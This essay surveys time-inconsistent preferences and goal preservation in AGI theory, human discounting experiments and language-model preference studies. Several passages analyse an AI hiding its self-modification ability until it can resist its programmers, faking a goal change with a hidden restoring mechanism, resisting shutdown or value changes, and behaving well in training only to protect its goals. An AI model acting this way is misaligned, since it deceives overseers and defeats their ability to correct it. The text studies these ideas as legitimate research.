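Miller and Yampolskiy list six reasons why an AGI might leave its time-inconsistent preferences alone, at least at first. One is that it may be unable to change them. Its creators may have locked its utility function because they believed they had given it good goals and wanted to protect those goals. If the locked function is a sliding formula, the formula stays fixed but the ranking it produces still shifts every day, which may not be what the creators wanted.

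The AGI may also be unwilling to rewrite its utility function, either because it dislikes modifying itself or because removing one conflict would mean giving up something else it values. Miller and Yampolskiy compare it to someone who is drawn to very charitable people but dislikes coming second to strangers, and who might not want to lose either feeling. The comparison is imperfect because this person has both feelings at once, while the AGI on Monday doesn't care about what it will want on Tuesday. The comparison fits Armstrong's two rewards better, because an agent that valued its capacity for both might refuse to freeze its weights.

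Third, the AGI might find another way to bind its later self. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that, besides making ordinary commitments, it could reduce its later self's intelligence or limit the information that self has. The later self would know what the earlier one wanted and that the earlier one was better at making decisions, so it might follow the old plan rather than risk a serious mistake. This would work only if the earlier self could foresee most of the situations the later one would face. Even then, a less capable self might carry out the plan badly.

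The AGI might instead postpone the change. If it wanted to escape human control, it might hide its ability to modify itself until it was strong enough to resist its programmers. It might also put off the change to pursue distant resources, some of which move permanently out of reach every moment as the universe expands. An AGI that wanted those resources might not spend even a few nanoseconds on its own preferences. Both reasons affect only when the AGI makes the change, but a long delay would alter which ranking it ended up preserving.

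The sixth reason comes from relativity. The new formula depends on m, the time since the change, but less time passes for a clock that travels very fast or sits in a strong gravitational field. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine an AGI that sends a copy of itself to another solar system. Suppose both copies adopted the new formula on the same day, and when they meet again, nine days have passed for the one at home and one day for the traveller. They can share either 16 today or 20 tomorrow. The copy at home will wait for anything above 17.60, so it prefers the 20, but the traveller would need more than 24, so it prefers the 16. Two copies that discounted exponentially at the same constant rate would agree, because their weights depend only on the delay still to come.

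Relativity seems to be less of an obstacle for a single agent, which needs a clock but not one that everyone shares. If it measures both the time since the change and the time left until the reward on its own clock, the two add up to the same total throughout a given journey, so its weight on a reward at the journey's end doesn't change. Relativity is a more serious problem for an AGI that leaves its preferences alone and binds its later self with a rule about elapsed time. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that the later self could look for a way to influence the clock. If it had to wait thirty days by a clock on Earth, for example, it could travel at high speed so that the wait seemed shorter.

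### Changing the ranking to influence others

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, examine Omohundro's case of conflict in more detail. They think an AGI would usually modify its utility function only if it expected the change to produce better results by its old function, it cared how other agents treated it, and those agents could at least partly observe what it wanted.

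Miller and colleagues argue that the first condition can be met because changing the utility function can itself be part of the behaviour that the old function favours, so the AGI can't always get the same benefit by acting differently and keeping the old function. Suppose an AGI promises Alice a reward if she treats it well. Once she has done so, it gains nothing by giving her the reward, and she knows this in advance, so she doesn't cooperate. If it could visibly give itself a strong dislike of breaking promises, she would believe it, and it might gain more from her cooperation than it lost by rewarding her. An agent that must agree with another on how to divide $100 could also make itself hate any share below $80. This works well unless the other agent has done the same, and then neither gets anything.

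These changes create the kind of disagreement between earlier and later selves that the hyperbolic agent's rewrite removes. Before the change, the AGI would most like to be trusted and then break its promise to pay, but afterwards it would rather pay. It ranks the same future outcomes differently on the two dates, so an agent with time-consistent preferences can have good reason to make them inconsistent. Miller and colleagues observe that the earlier self would prefer to fake the change, perhaps by hiding a mechanism that later restores the old utility function. The later self would then spend resources searching for that mechanism.

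A series of such changes can also undo the original goal. In one of their examples, an AGI that wants only paperclips forms an alliance with one that wants only thumbtacks, and both adopt a utility function that gives the two products equal weight. They then meet a stronger AGI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its preferences. Suppose, for illustration, that war would leave 40 paperclips and 40 thumbtacks, while surrender would leave no paperclips and 100 thumbtacks. War is worth 40 under the shared function and surrender is worth 50, so they surrender. The first AGI ends up hating paperclips, even though each change was the better option according to the function it had at the time.

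So even if an agent applies Omohundro's test every time, its first goal may not survive. The first AGI could have guarded against this by adding a clause to the shared function that penalised any later change that was worse by its original standard. But its ally would have had less reason to trust it, because the clause would keep part of the old goal in force.

Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't conflict with these examples, because it assumes that nothing in the environment responds to the agent's utility function. Miller and colleagues expect that assumption to be roughly true for an AGI much more powerful than everyone else. They think that in fierce competition between equals, the survivors might give up almost all of their original goals for whatever helps them influence one another.

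### Agents with a sliding planning horizon

Some theoretical agents count every reward up to a fixed number of steps ahead and ignore all later ones. The best known is a version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which no computer can run exactly. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, treats those with shorter programs as more likely, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Hibbard describes a version with a constant horizon of m steps. Because that horizon moves forward with the agent, the agent is time-inconsistent.

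Whether the agent would try to correct this inconsistency depends on how it plans. In Hibbard's formula, the agent assumes, when it values a future, that its later choices will maximise the total as calculated now. At the next step it recalculates with a later horizon and may choose something else. The agent is naive in that it does not anticipate this change, so it has no reason to alter its horizon. Everitt and colleagues add that agents that treat themselves as separate from the environment, as AIXI does, are typically what they call "ignorant". Such agents might alter their own code by accident, but not to make their plans consistent.

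Now suppose that a sliding-horizon agent does foresee its own later choices. Take the agent that counts only the present step and the next, and never collects a reward because waiting one more step always brings a slightly larger one. At the first step, it could freeze its weights at 1 for the first two steps and 0 for all later steps. It would then collect the reward of 2/3 at the second step, which is much better by its present standard than getting nothing.

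After the second step, though, it would be indifferent to everything. An agent with a horizon of a thousand steps would lose all its preferences after a thousand steps. Freezing the ranking makes a hyperbolic discounter more and more patient, but it leaves a sliding-horizon agent with no preferences once its original horizon has passed. That might be acceptable in a system its owners plan to retire on a known date, but a serious fault in one they expect to run a power station.

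The agent doesn't have to choose this particular change. At the first step it cares only about the first two steps, so goal preservation gives it no reason to favor either a successor with this change or one that carries out the two-step plan, then makes a new one, and so on indefinitely. A designer who wants a long-lived agent could avoid the problem with a constant discount factor. With γ = 0.999, for example, the weights add up to 1,000, as they do with a thousand-step horizon, but they never reach zero and the agent has no inconsistency to repair.

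## Philosophical arguments about AI: does rationality require keeping one's goals?

An agent may later want something entirely different, such as cakes instead of paperclips. Many AI theorists expect a rational machine to prevent such a change. They could mean that allowing the change would be irrational, that rational agents will usually prevent it, or that the machines people actually build will prevent it. These claims need different evidence. Rational agents might nearly always keep their goals even if rationality doesn't require it, and a machine might keep its goals only because its designers locked them.

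### Bostrom's claim

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defended two theses about very intelligent machines. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. For example, a machine whose goal is to calculate digits of π and a machine whose goal is to paint a company's logo on the moon would both benefit from more resources, and both would be stopped if someone switched them off. Bostrom's list of such intermediate goals also includes better technology, greater intelligence and the preservation of the agent's own final goals.

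His case for goal preservation is much the same as Omohundro's. If the goal of the machine that calculates π changed, it would probably calculate fewer digits, which is a worse outcome by its present goal. Omohundro called the tendency to prevent such changes a "drive". *Instrumental succession*, a paper on the gradual transfer of agency to AI, reports that critics found this word too suggestive of human motivation, and that Bostrom restated the drives as "instrumental values" for a similar reason.

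Bostrom argues that these values would improve an agent's chances of success across a wide range of goals and situations, so a wide range of agents will probably pursue them. Gallow objects to this inference in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many projects, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. A machine might likewise do better if its goal were safe from change, but have more urgent things to do than protect it.

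In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin adds that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and argues that two leading accounts undermine it.

### An argument that dropping a goal is not irrational

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* shows the difference. A madman wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that he can do it only by pressing a certain button. If he intends to press it, his intentions are consistent with each other, even if he has no good reason to want a war.

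The argument can be set out in five steps.

1. Bostrom's thesis concerns only means-rationality, because he allows an intelligent agent to have almost any final goal.
2. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has. It doesn't tell the agent which goals to have.
3. Until the agent drops a goal, it can do everything that the goal requires of it at the time.
4. Once the agent has dropped the goal, it may do nothing further to achieve it, but the goal is no longer one that it has.
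5. So there is no time at which the agent fails to take a required means to a goal it has, and means-rationality does not forbid the change.

In an example from the discussion of the paper, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons this goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. Judged by the goal she abandoned, this would be a failure, but Southan does not count it as one because Ronya no longer has that goal on Tuesday.

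The argument sets aside other reasons for keeping a goal. A person who stops caring about having consistent values might become less happy, and someone who thinks murder is wrong has a moral reason not to become a person who wants to commit it. Bostrom's thesis is meant to cover machines that have no well-being and no moral beliefs, so it can't rely on either reason.

The argument now rests on the claim that means-rationality covers only goals the agent has, and Southan has since written that timing is not the real issue. The title comes from an earlier draft. Southan kept it when the argument changed because the journal might have treated a retitled paper as a new submission.

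Southan also accepts that keeping a goal is usually rational and usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. The argument is meant to show only that dropping a goal is not *irrational*. But the paper's abstract rejects the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals. That rejection doesn't follow from the argument, because rational agents may tend to do things that rationality does not require.

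### What the agent can foresee

Most critics in the online discussion objected that, before the change, the agent still has its goal and can foresee that the change will make the goal less likely to be achieved. One critic adapted an example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose interest overnight and never finish. She knows this but doesn't press the button.

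According to the critic, Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she wants the wall to be blue, and she knows that it won't be unless she still wants this tomorrow. Her mistake doesn't depend on whether the wall gets painted, since a person can take every sensible step towards a goal and still fail. Someone is means-irrational if they knowingly leave out a necessary step.

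Southan and colleagues anticipate this and call it the delay objection. They agree that an agent usually shouldn't let itself run out of the means it will need later, so Marian would be irrational to throw away her paint. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. If Marian loses the goal, the failure comes only after she no longer has it, so she never fails at a goal she still has.

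This reply seems to prove too much. Suppose a woman wants her house to go to a friend after her death. She knows that this requires a will, but she never writes one. When the house goes to someone else, she is dead and has no goals, so she too doesn't fail at a goal she has at the time. Yet she plainly neglected the means to something she wanted. If her case is different from Marian's, it must be because a goal can't be a means to its own achievement. But wanting a blue wall tomorrow would get Marian to pick up the brush, and in that respect the goal is as useful to her as the paint.

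The argument works better for an agent that drops a goal on the spot. On a common view, rationality forbids only the combination of intending an end, believing that it requires some further step, and not intending to take that step. Someone who intends to swim in a race tomorrow, and learns that she has to register online, can avoid this combination by registering or by giving up the race. If Marian gave up on the wall on the first day, she would be just as coherent. Her mistake is to keep wanting a blue wall while declining to press the button.

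A person can sometimes give up a goal just by deciding to. A program that edits its own code has to decide on the edit while it still has the old goal, so its position is closer to Marian's than to the swimmer's. Omohundro and Bostrom had this case in mind.

Marian's goal, her belief about the button and her decision all belong to the first day, so the objection to her doesn't require her to agree with her earlier or later selves. Even someone who holds that rationality concerns only an agent's present state of mind can criticise her. In this respect, the case for goal preservation is stronger than the case against the agent that takes the 16 on Tuesday, because that agent had no conflict within either day.

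But the objection supports only a limited requirement. It gives Marian no reason to get her old goal back once she has lost it, and it does not apply if she couldn't have foreseen the loss. She may also have other goals, and if pressing the button meant missing a friend's wedding, she could reasonably give up on the wall.

### What it is to have a goal

Several critics thought the argument works only for very short-sighted agents. Suppose a machine can make 10 paperclips today in either of two ways. With the first, it will make another 10 tomorrow. The second will make it want cakes tomorrow instead. If it looks only at today, it is indifferent between them. If it counts the paperclips on both days, keeping its goal gives 20 and changing it gives 10, so it has a reason to refuse the change.

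Southan replies that short-sightedness is irrelevant, because an agent can look far ahead and still not mind failing at a goal it will no longer have. The agent also doesn't have to judge the future by the goal it will have then. An agent that did so would want to give itself a goal that is very easy to satisfy, as the hedonistic agent does in Everitt and colleagues' model. Southan argues that abandoning a goal doesn't have to satisfy any goal, as long as it doesn't frustrate one.

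Some human goals do work like this. A person who plans to have cake tomorrow usually wants it only if they will still feel like it, and would not mind learning that they won't. Ronya's goal may be of this kind, in which case she loses nothing by dropping it. Marian's goal, as the critic describes it, is that the wall should be blue, and it does not depend on what she will want. Commenters gave Gandhi's refusal to kill as a clearer example of such a goal, because he would presumably have resisted any attempt to make him want to kill.

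Southan thinks that a final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, so an agent can have final goals it has no wish to protect. Another critic doubted that these are goals in the usual sense. The critic argued that a system with a goal must have some mechanism that steers its decisions towards outcomes it expects to achieve the goal, and that this mechanism would also steer it away from deciding to abandon the goal. Southan agreed that this was the issue the paper needed to say more about, and was already writing another paper on it.

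So the reply to the delay objection holds for goals that lapse when the agent stops wanting them, but not for goals about how the world should turn out. Bostrom's examples are of the second kind: a machine that wants as many digits of π as possible calculated wants this whether or not it will stay interested. His claim is still too broad if it covers every possible final goal, because an agent could have goals like Ronya's.

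### An agent with randomly chosen desires

Even if rationality required some agents to protect their goals, it would not follow that most agents will. Gallow investigates what agents are likely to do, using an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia. He assigns each possible outcome a number for how well it would satisfy Sia's desires. Since any desires are compatible with intelligence, he treats these numbers as randomly chosen. They are independent of one another, and each has the same expected value and is equally likely to fall above or below it by any given amount. Sia then picks the act with the highest expected utility.

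In a single decision between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the acts are. A preference about keeping its desires can appear only if Sia has a further choice to make later. Gallow supposes that Sia can either keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them, in which case it will certainly choose *a*.

If Sia cares only about getting *a* or *b*, there is a 50% chance that it prefers *b*, in which case it will want to keep its desires. Otherwise it prefers *a*, which it will get whether or not its desires change, so it is indifferent.

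Sia might also care about whether its desires change. It then compares three outcomes: *a* with the old desires, *b* with the old desires, and *a* with the new desires. Sia keeps its desires unless it likes *a* with the new desires best. Gallow shows that the chance of keeping them is more than 50%. If the three values come from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the favourite, so the chance is two thirds. With nine later options instead of two, the chance would be nine tenths, because Sia can choose the best of nine outcomes if it keeps its desires but gets only one if it changes them.

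Gallow calls Sia biased towards an act if Sia is more likely to choose it than if every available act had an equal chance. Such an act can still be improbable. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but are unlikely to say either.

The result also depends on how Sia plans, because an agent that can rely on itself to follow its plans has less need to protect its desires. Gallow's Sia expects to act on whatever desires it has at the time. A resolute Sia could instead carry out today's plan even after its desires had changed. It could then get *b* with new desires as well, which makes four outcomes, two with the old desires and two with the new. If the values of all four came from the same distribution, Sia would be just as likely to change its desires as to keep them.

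### How far the result supports Bostrom

Gallow thinks desire preservation is the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, and expects the same mechanism to operate in many other decisions. But Gallow knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions Sia might face, and so can't say how often the bias will appear. Other decisions favor changing a desire. If Sia wants only to press the button on its left as often as possible, but pressing it will make Sia want to press the one on its right, then Sia can't act on its goal without losing it.

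The model may understate the bias in one respect. In the model, how much Sia likes *a* with its old desires is unrelated to how much it likes *a* with new ones, so a random Sia is as likely to enjoy a change of desires for its own sake as to dislike it. An agent that wants digits of π presumably cares about the digits and hardly at all about what it will want when it gets them. It is closer to the Sia that cares only about *a* and *b*, which never prefers the change.

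The model may overstate how much effort an agent would make. When Sia prefers *a* anyway, it won't make any effort to protect its desires. If there were ten later options and the new desires led Sia to pick one at random, it would have a reason to protect its current desires nine times out of ten, but that reason could be weak if it liked several options almost equally. Gallow pointed out this same difference between valuing something and pursuing it in Bostrom's argument.

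The model also assumes that Sia scores every outcome by its present desires, including outcomes in which it no longer has them. Southan and colleagues dispute this assumption. If Sia instead ignored whatever happened after its desires changed, Gallow's comparison would be impossible. The result therefore supports the claim that agents of a certain kind will tend to keep their goals, but it doesn't show that rational agents must be of that kind.

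Gallow found two other biases, towards acts that leave less to chance and towards acts that lead to more choices later. Neither is a bias towards survival. If Sia can either stop at a safe option or play Russian roulette, and gets to choose again each time it survives, the bias towards more choices favours playing. Gallow found no general bias towards acquiring resources or technology either. One critic objected that the single-decision results don't address instrumental convergence, which is about getting into a better position for later. The result about desires avoids this objection because it depends on what Sia can do at the next stage.

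Bostrom used the convergence thesis to argue that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligent machine. Gallow thinks the bias towards keeping desires supports this conclusion weakly at most. Sia may resist being shut down by people who want to change its desires, but people may also be useful to it, and other considerations could outweigh the bias.

### Why expect a fixed goal when people revise theirs?

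People often give up goals that once mattered to them, and they are more intelligent than any animal that doesn't. It may therefore seem odd to expect a machine much more intelligent than people to keep one goal forever.

One answer comes from the definition of a utility maximiser. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, gives the usual argument that a machine that cares only about maximising its utility function will never knowingly choose an action that alters the function. The case of Sia's buttons is an exception, but greater intelligence would still make such a machine better at protecting its goal, not more inclined to question it. The argument applies only to agents that fit this definition, and people may not.

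Another answer is that people don't revise their deepest goals either. A commenter in the online discussion *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* suggests that when people reason about ethics, they weigh some of their desires against others. Human instincts don't automatically fit together, so thinking about the same thing in two ways can produce conflicting desires. But reasoning can't create a desire from nothing. If someone says it is ethical to buy bananas and paint them purple, we are unlikely to be moved unless their reason appeals to something we already care about.

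If this is right, a person who gives up a career to look after a parent has not changed their final goals, so they are not a counterexample to Bostrom. This view is hard to test, though, because we could explain any change of heart by a desire that was there all along. It also gives some reason to expect machines to change course, since a system with many conflicting desires might do so as often as a person does. One participant in the discussion of Southan's paper expected the goals of real AI systems to emerge from complex networks rather than being written into the code as a single function.

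Another explanation, from Southan, is that people may be ends-rational, meaning that they can examine a final goal, find no good reason for it and drop it. Someone who values consistency for its own sake, for example, might decide that it doesn't matter. Southan takes no position on whether people are like this, but assumes that a superintelligent machine would not be, because Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is usually understood to allow a very intelligent agent to pursue a goal that it has no good reason to have. Anyone who thinks that sufficient intelligence would bring better goals is therefore rejecting the orthogonality thesis as well as the claim about goal preservation.

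### Goals and the way a machine is built

A commenter who accepted much of Southan's argument thought AI systems would probably protect their goals anyway, because humans roughly do, current AI systems seem to do so to some extent, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. The commenter also thought that attempts to formally describe an agent that doesn't mind having its goals changed had so far been unsatisfactory.

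Training might favour such systems too. A system that behaves well in training only so that its developers won't change its goals can score as highly as one that has adopted the goals they intended. If training produces the first kind more easily, that kind may be the more likely result.

Southan found this line of argument plausible but pointed out that it is narrower than Bostrom's. It relies on present methods, so it applies only to systems that resemble present ones, while Bostrom wanted a conclusion about almost any superintelligent agent. The narrower claim may be more useful to someone deciding how to build the next system, and experiments can test it.

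A machine's design can also determine whether it keeps its goal, without any reasoning by the machine, as when its designers lock the goal. A machine that prefers to keep its goal can still lose it through further training that it doesn't notice or can't prevent. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has warned about gradual changes of this kind, which he calls goal drift. They can happen even to an agent that is perfectly rational by Bostrom's standard, because having a reason to prevent a change doesn't give the agent the power to do so.

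## Experiments: what people and language models do

To observe a preference reversal, a researcher has to offer someone the same dated payments twice, once well in advance and once when the earlier payment is due. In most studies of discounting, researchers ask all their questions on one day and vary only the delays. Such a study can show that someone's preferences are not stationary, but not that the person will abandon a plan.

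In a classic study, *Some Empirical Evidence on Dynamic Inconsistency* (1981), Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would want later in place of a sum they could have now. Their answers implied a much lower yearly discount rate for long delays than for short ones. If they had discounted money exponentially, the yearly rate would have been the same for every delay. Despite its title, the paper tests stationarity rather than dynamic consistency, because Thaler did not ask people again later to see whether they had changed their minds.

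### Asking the same people twice

Halevy tested all three conditions on first-year students in weekly economics tutorials at the University of British Columbia. The students had to attend anyway, so collecting a later payment took no extra effort, and they had little reason to fear that the experimenters would not return to pay them.

In the first week, each student chose between $100 at once and a payment a week later, which ranged from $99 to $110 in steps of a dollar. The amount at which the student switched to the later payment measured the price of a week's wait. The student then made the same choices with both payments moved four weeks into the future. Four weeks later the student chose again between those two dates, which were now that day and the following week. (Everyone also answered a version with payments of around $10, and most were paid according to that one.)

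This gives three prices for each student. If the two prices from the first week are equal, the student's preferences are stationary. If the price set in advance equals the price set four weeks later for the same dates, the student is time-consistent. If the price of waiting from "now" is the same in the first week and four weeks later, the student is time-invariant. A student who is time-invariant but biased towards the present might give $105, $102 and $105. One who gives $103, $103 and $106 meets the first-week test for stationarity but then becomes more impatient than planned.

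In the main experiment, 61 of the 117 students changed their price for waiting between the same two dates. A one-day study would have missed 25 of them, because their first-week choices were stationary, and 18 of those 25 became more impatient. It would also have wrongly classed as inconsistent 15 students who failed the stationarity test but kept to their plans. In total, it would have misjudged 40 students, about a third. Only 12 students showed the pattern that hyperbolic discounting is supposed to produce, in which the price of waiting from "now" stays the same over time but differs from the price set in advance. Of those 12, only 3 were biased towards the present.

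A coin toss decided whether the early or the late choice would count, so students might have made the two choices match just to avoid a gamble. Halevy therefore ran a second version with 59 students, who knew only that there would be a second part and were paid only for their choices in it. The results were similar. Some of the changes between early and late choices were also very small. If switching points a dollar apart count as equal, the share of time-consistent students rises from 48% to almost 60% in the main experiment, and from 42% to 56% in the second version.

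Janssens, Kramer and Swart (2017), in *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting*, ran a similar experiment with adults from farming households in rural Nigeria. Each person divided ten vouchers between two dates a month apart. Vouchers for the later date were always worth 200 naira each, and those for the sooner date were worth between 100 and 200. Participants first divided vouchers between "in two months" and "in three months", and then, after a break for survey questions, between "tomorrow" and "in one month". Two months later, interviewers returned without warning to 240 of them, showed them their earlier division for the dates now approaching, and let them change it. The stakes were high, since the maximum payment of 2,000 naira was about three days' earnings for those with jobs.

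| What the choices satisfied | Halevy, main (117) | Halevy, second version (59) | Janssens and colleagues (240) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary and time-consistent | 35.0% | 37.3% | 37.1% |
| Time-consistent only | 12.8% | 5.1% | 19.2% |
| Stationary only | 21.4% | 20.3% | 19.6% |
| Neither | 30.8% | 37.3% | 24.2% |

The columns are surprisingly similar given how different the participants and tasks were. In Nigeria, 43.8% of participants changed their division, but only 10.4% of all participants showed present bias both in the first round and in their later change. Someone who measured only one of these two kinds of failure would have greatly overestimated the number of hyperbolic discounters.

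### Why people changed their choices

Most of the participants were living through the months between planting and harvest, when money is short. Janssens and colleagues had weekly records of their finances, and picked out those who could not easily borrow and whose households had lost more than 80% of their wealth between the two rounds. Among these people, 47% moved money to the sooner date in the second round without having shown any bias towards the present in the first. Among everyone else, 18% did. (The hard-pressed group was small, roughly a tenth of the sample to judge by these percentages.)

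A farmer who planned to wait for the money, but wants it tomorrow after losing most of the family's savings, is like the family that cancels its picnic when it rains. The farmer's circumstances changed along with the choice, and the farmer might have agreed in advance that a bad month would be a reason to take the money early. Such choices are time-inconsistent by the experiment's definition, which compares only amounts and dates. They need not be preference reversals in the stricter sense, which requires that nothing has changed except the time.

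Halevy suspects something similar of the Canadian students. In the main experiment, 25 of them refused every offer to wait in at least one of the two lists where $100 was available at once. Only 4 of these were time-invariant, as one would expect if they were short of cash in one of the two weeks. But a shortage of cash does not explain every change, because 53 of the students who were never that impatient had stationary preferences, and 15 of them still changed their choices.

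Students who failed only the stationarity test may have been cautious. Someone who doubts that the experimenter will return may take the money now, but be willing to wait an extra week if the experimenter does return in week four. Sozou's agent keeps its plans for the same reason, since it learns that the risk is low when a promise survives.

Using money also makes these experiments harder to interpret, because people with savings or credit don't have to spend a payment when they receive it. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger asked people to schedule work as well as money, and reported that choices about work were time-inconsistent on average while choices about money were consistent. Halevy thinks the difference may come from the experiment's design, since people made their first choices about work in a laboratory and their later ones online. The two-date experiments show that many people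 revise such choices and that one-day tests often fail to predict who will. They don't show how many people would do so if their circumstances stayed the same between the two dates.

### Language models choosing between dates

A language model is a program, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that has learned to produce text from a very large amount of human writing. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked such models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated this for many pairs drawn from 500 outcomes to test whether a model's answers fitted a single utility function. Larger models' answers fitted better, and in the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, like that of the academic who prefers the first post to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. The largest models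 thus nearly met the economists' minimal definition of rationality, which covers preferences at one time.

To measure discounting, the researchers asked language models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 paid one to sixty months later. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model would choose half the time. If that sum was $2,000 for a delay of a year, for example, the model's weight on a payment a year away was 1/2. They fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic curve to these weights. The hyperbolic curve closely matched the answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, while the exponential curve matched them poorly. Models with higher scores on a general test of knowledge tended to fit the hyperbolic curve better and the exponential curve worse.

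Mazeika and colleagues infer that the larger models give considerable weight to the distant future, but the shape of a discount curve doesn't determine how patient an agent is. A hyperbolic discounter with weights 1/(1+t), where t is in months, values a payment five years away at less than 2% of its full amount, while an exponential discounter who takes off 1% a month values it at about 55%. The main analysis also excluded models whose answers did not form a consistent discount curve, so the trend does not cover them.

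Those exclusions matter because such failures may be common. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), a study of whether models reason and choose as people do, used smaller sums, with later payments of about $25, $55 or $85, and a single neutral instruction. One would expect a model to choose the later payment more often when the premium for waiting is larger and the wait is shorter. The study reports that most models' choices did not follow this pattern, including those of several models that work through a problem before answering. Neither a hyperbolic nor an exponential discount curve describes the choices of such a model.

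Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave language models a questionnaire that psychologists designed for people. They summarised the answers by k in the hyperbolic formula 1/(1+kt), with t in days. The human comparison group had a k of about 0.013, so a payment lost half its value to them in about 77 days. The models' values were below 0.005, so halving took more than 200 days. The models therefore did not simply copy the human curve, although Miller and Yampolskiy's suggestion that an AI could inherit human inconsistency might have led one to expect it. Reasoning in writing before answering made a small model more biased towards the present and a slightly larger one more patient.

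Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models could take a deadline into account. They offered $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and told the model that only results within, for example, three years would count. With that deadline, the larger sum is worthless. Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, still chose the larger sum about half the time, mainly because it chose by the option's position on the page. Of the 30 models they tested, only some commercial ones, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that failed at longer deadlines.

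This complicates Mazeika and colleagues' defence of their method. They also found that models sometimes pick "A" or "B" whatever the letters stand for, and argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. They cancel the effect by presenting each pair in both orders. Their defence seems reasonable when two outcomes are close in value. But no sensible agent is indifferent between money that arrives before the deadline and money that arrives too late, so choosing by position can also be a sign that the model has not understood the question.

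### Wording, and whose preference it is

To test how far wording affects their results, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the questions and relabelled the options. The rankings of GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed much the same. These checks covered the models' general ranking of outcomes, not their discount curves.

Instructions can have a much larger effect than phrasing. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's choices between earlier and later options shift when the prompt encourages it to favour the future instead of the present. Models built for step-by-step reasoning, such as DeepSeek-Reasoner, chose later payments when the prompt favoured the future. Mazyaki and colleagues treat this as a useful quality in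 an assistant, which has to serve both patient and impatient people. It also means a discount rate measured under one prompt may not be a stable property of the model.

*EconEvals* (2025), a set of economic tests for language models, has the model choose "for a user" between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. The answer depends on what the model assumes about the user's debts and savings. A companion test specifies an interest rate for the model to apply, so the researchers can tell an unusual preference from bad arithmetic. Mazeika and colleagues instead ask for the model's own preference, but a model has no obvious use for $1,000. It might be answering as a typical person would, or as an accountant would advise.

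### What counts as the same agent later on

All these experiments compare a model's answers about different delays. In none of them does the model choose between the same two dates at two different times, as Halevy's students did. To run that test on a language model, researchers would first have to decide what counts as the same agent answering again.

Two separate sessions with a model share its weights, the numbers fixed by training, but nothing from the first session is available in the second unless someone supplies a record of it. Without such a record, and if the prompt doesn't mention the date, the model's chance of choosing 16 now over 30 tomorrow is the same on Tuesday as on Monday. The fixed weights therefore guarantee time invariance, which Halevy could not assume of the students. Since any two of the three conditions imply the third, a model of this kind that fails stationarity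 must also be time-inconsistent. A one-day experiment therefore seems to be enough to show time inconsistency in such a model, though it is not enough for people.

But this treats the weights as the agent, and the weights embody a fixed rule for answering questions, not a plan. Monday's session may favour waiting and Tuesday's may take the 16, but Tuesday's session never held Monday's preference and cannot find out about it, like Hedden's person who has forgotten what they used to think. It would be a mistake to call Tuesday's session irrational for disagreeing with Monday's, just as it would be a mistake to fault one copy of a chess program for not continuing another copy's game.

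The weights don't fully determine the model's preferences either. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a pattern of numbers to Qwen3-4B's internal activity while it ran, without retraining it, and this raised the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by a factor of about 3.4. A company can also replace the weights and keep the product's name, and then even time invariance isn't guaranteed.

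The comparison with a person is closer when a model works on one long task and can read its own earlier notes. A suitable test would have the model choose between the 16 and the 30 on a simulated Monday, write down its plan, and face the choice again on a simulated Tuesday, sometimes with the note and sometimes without it. If it waited only when it could see the note, it would be acting like a resolute agent. If it took the 16 despite seeing its plan to wait, it would have abandoned the plan in much the same sense as a person might.

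### Whether models object to having their values changed

An agent that protects its goals should object to changes in them, and object more to larger changes. Mazeika and colleagues looked for this pattern. If a model ranked saving a child from a terminal illness far above receiving a kayak, for example, they would describe a future in which it preferred the kayak and measure how it ranked that future among the other outcomes. They repeated this for many pairs and calculated the correlation between the size of each reversal and the utility the model assigned to it. The correlation would be near zero for a model that didn't care about such changes, and negative for one that objected most to the largest changes.

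The correlation fell as models got larger, so larger models were more averse to big reversals. This is roughly the pattern expected from Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, which judges a future change by the utility function it has now. Mazeika and colleagues caution that the result does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

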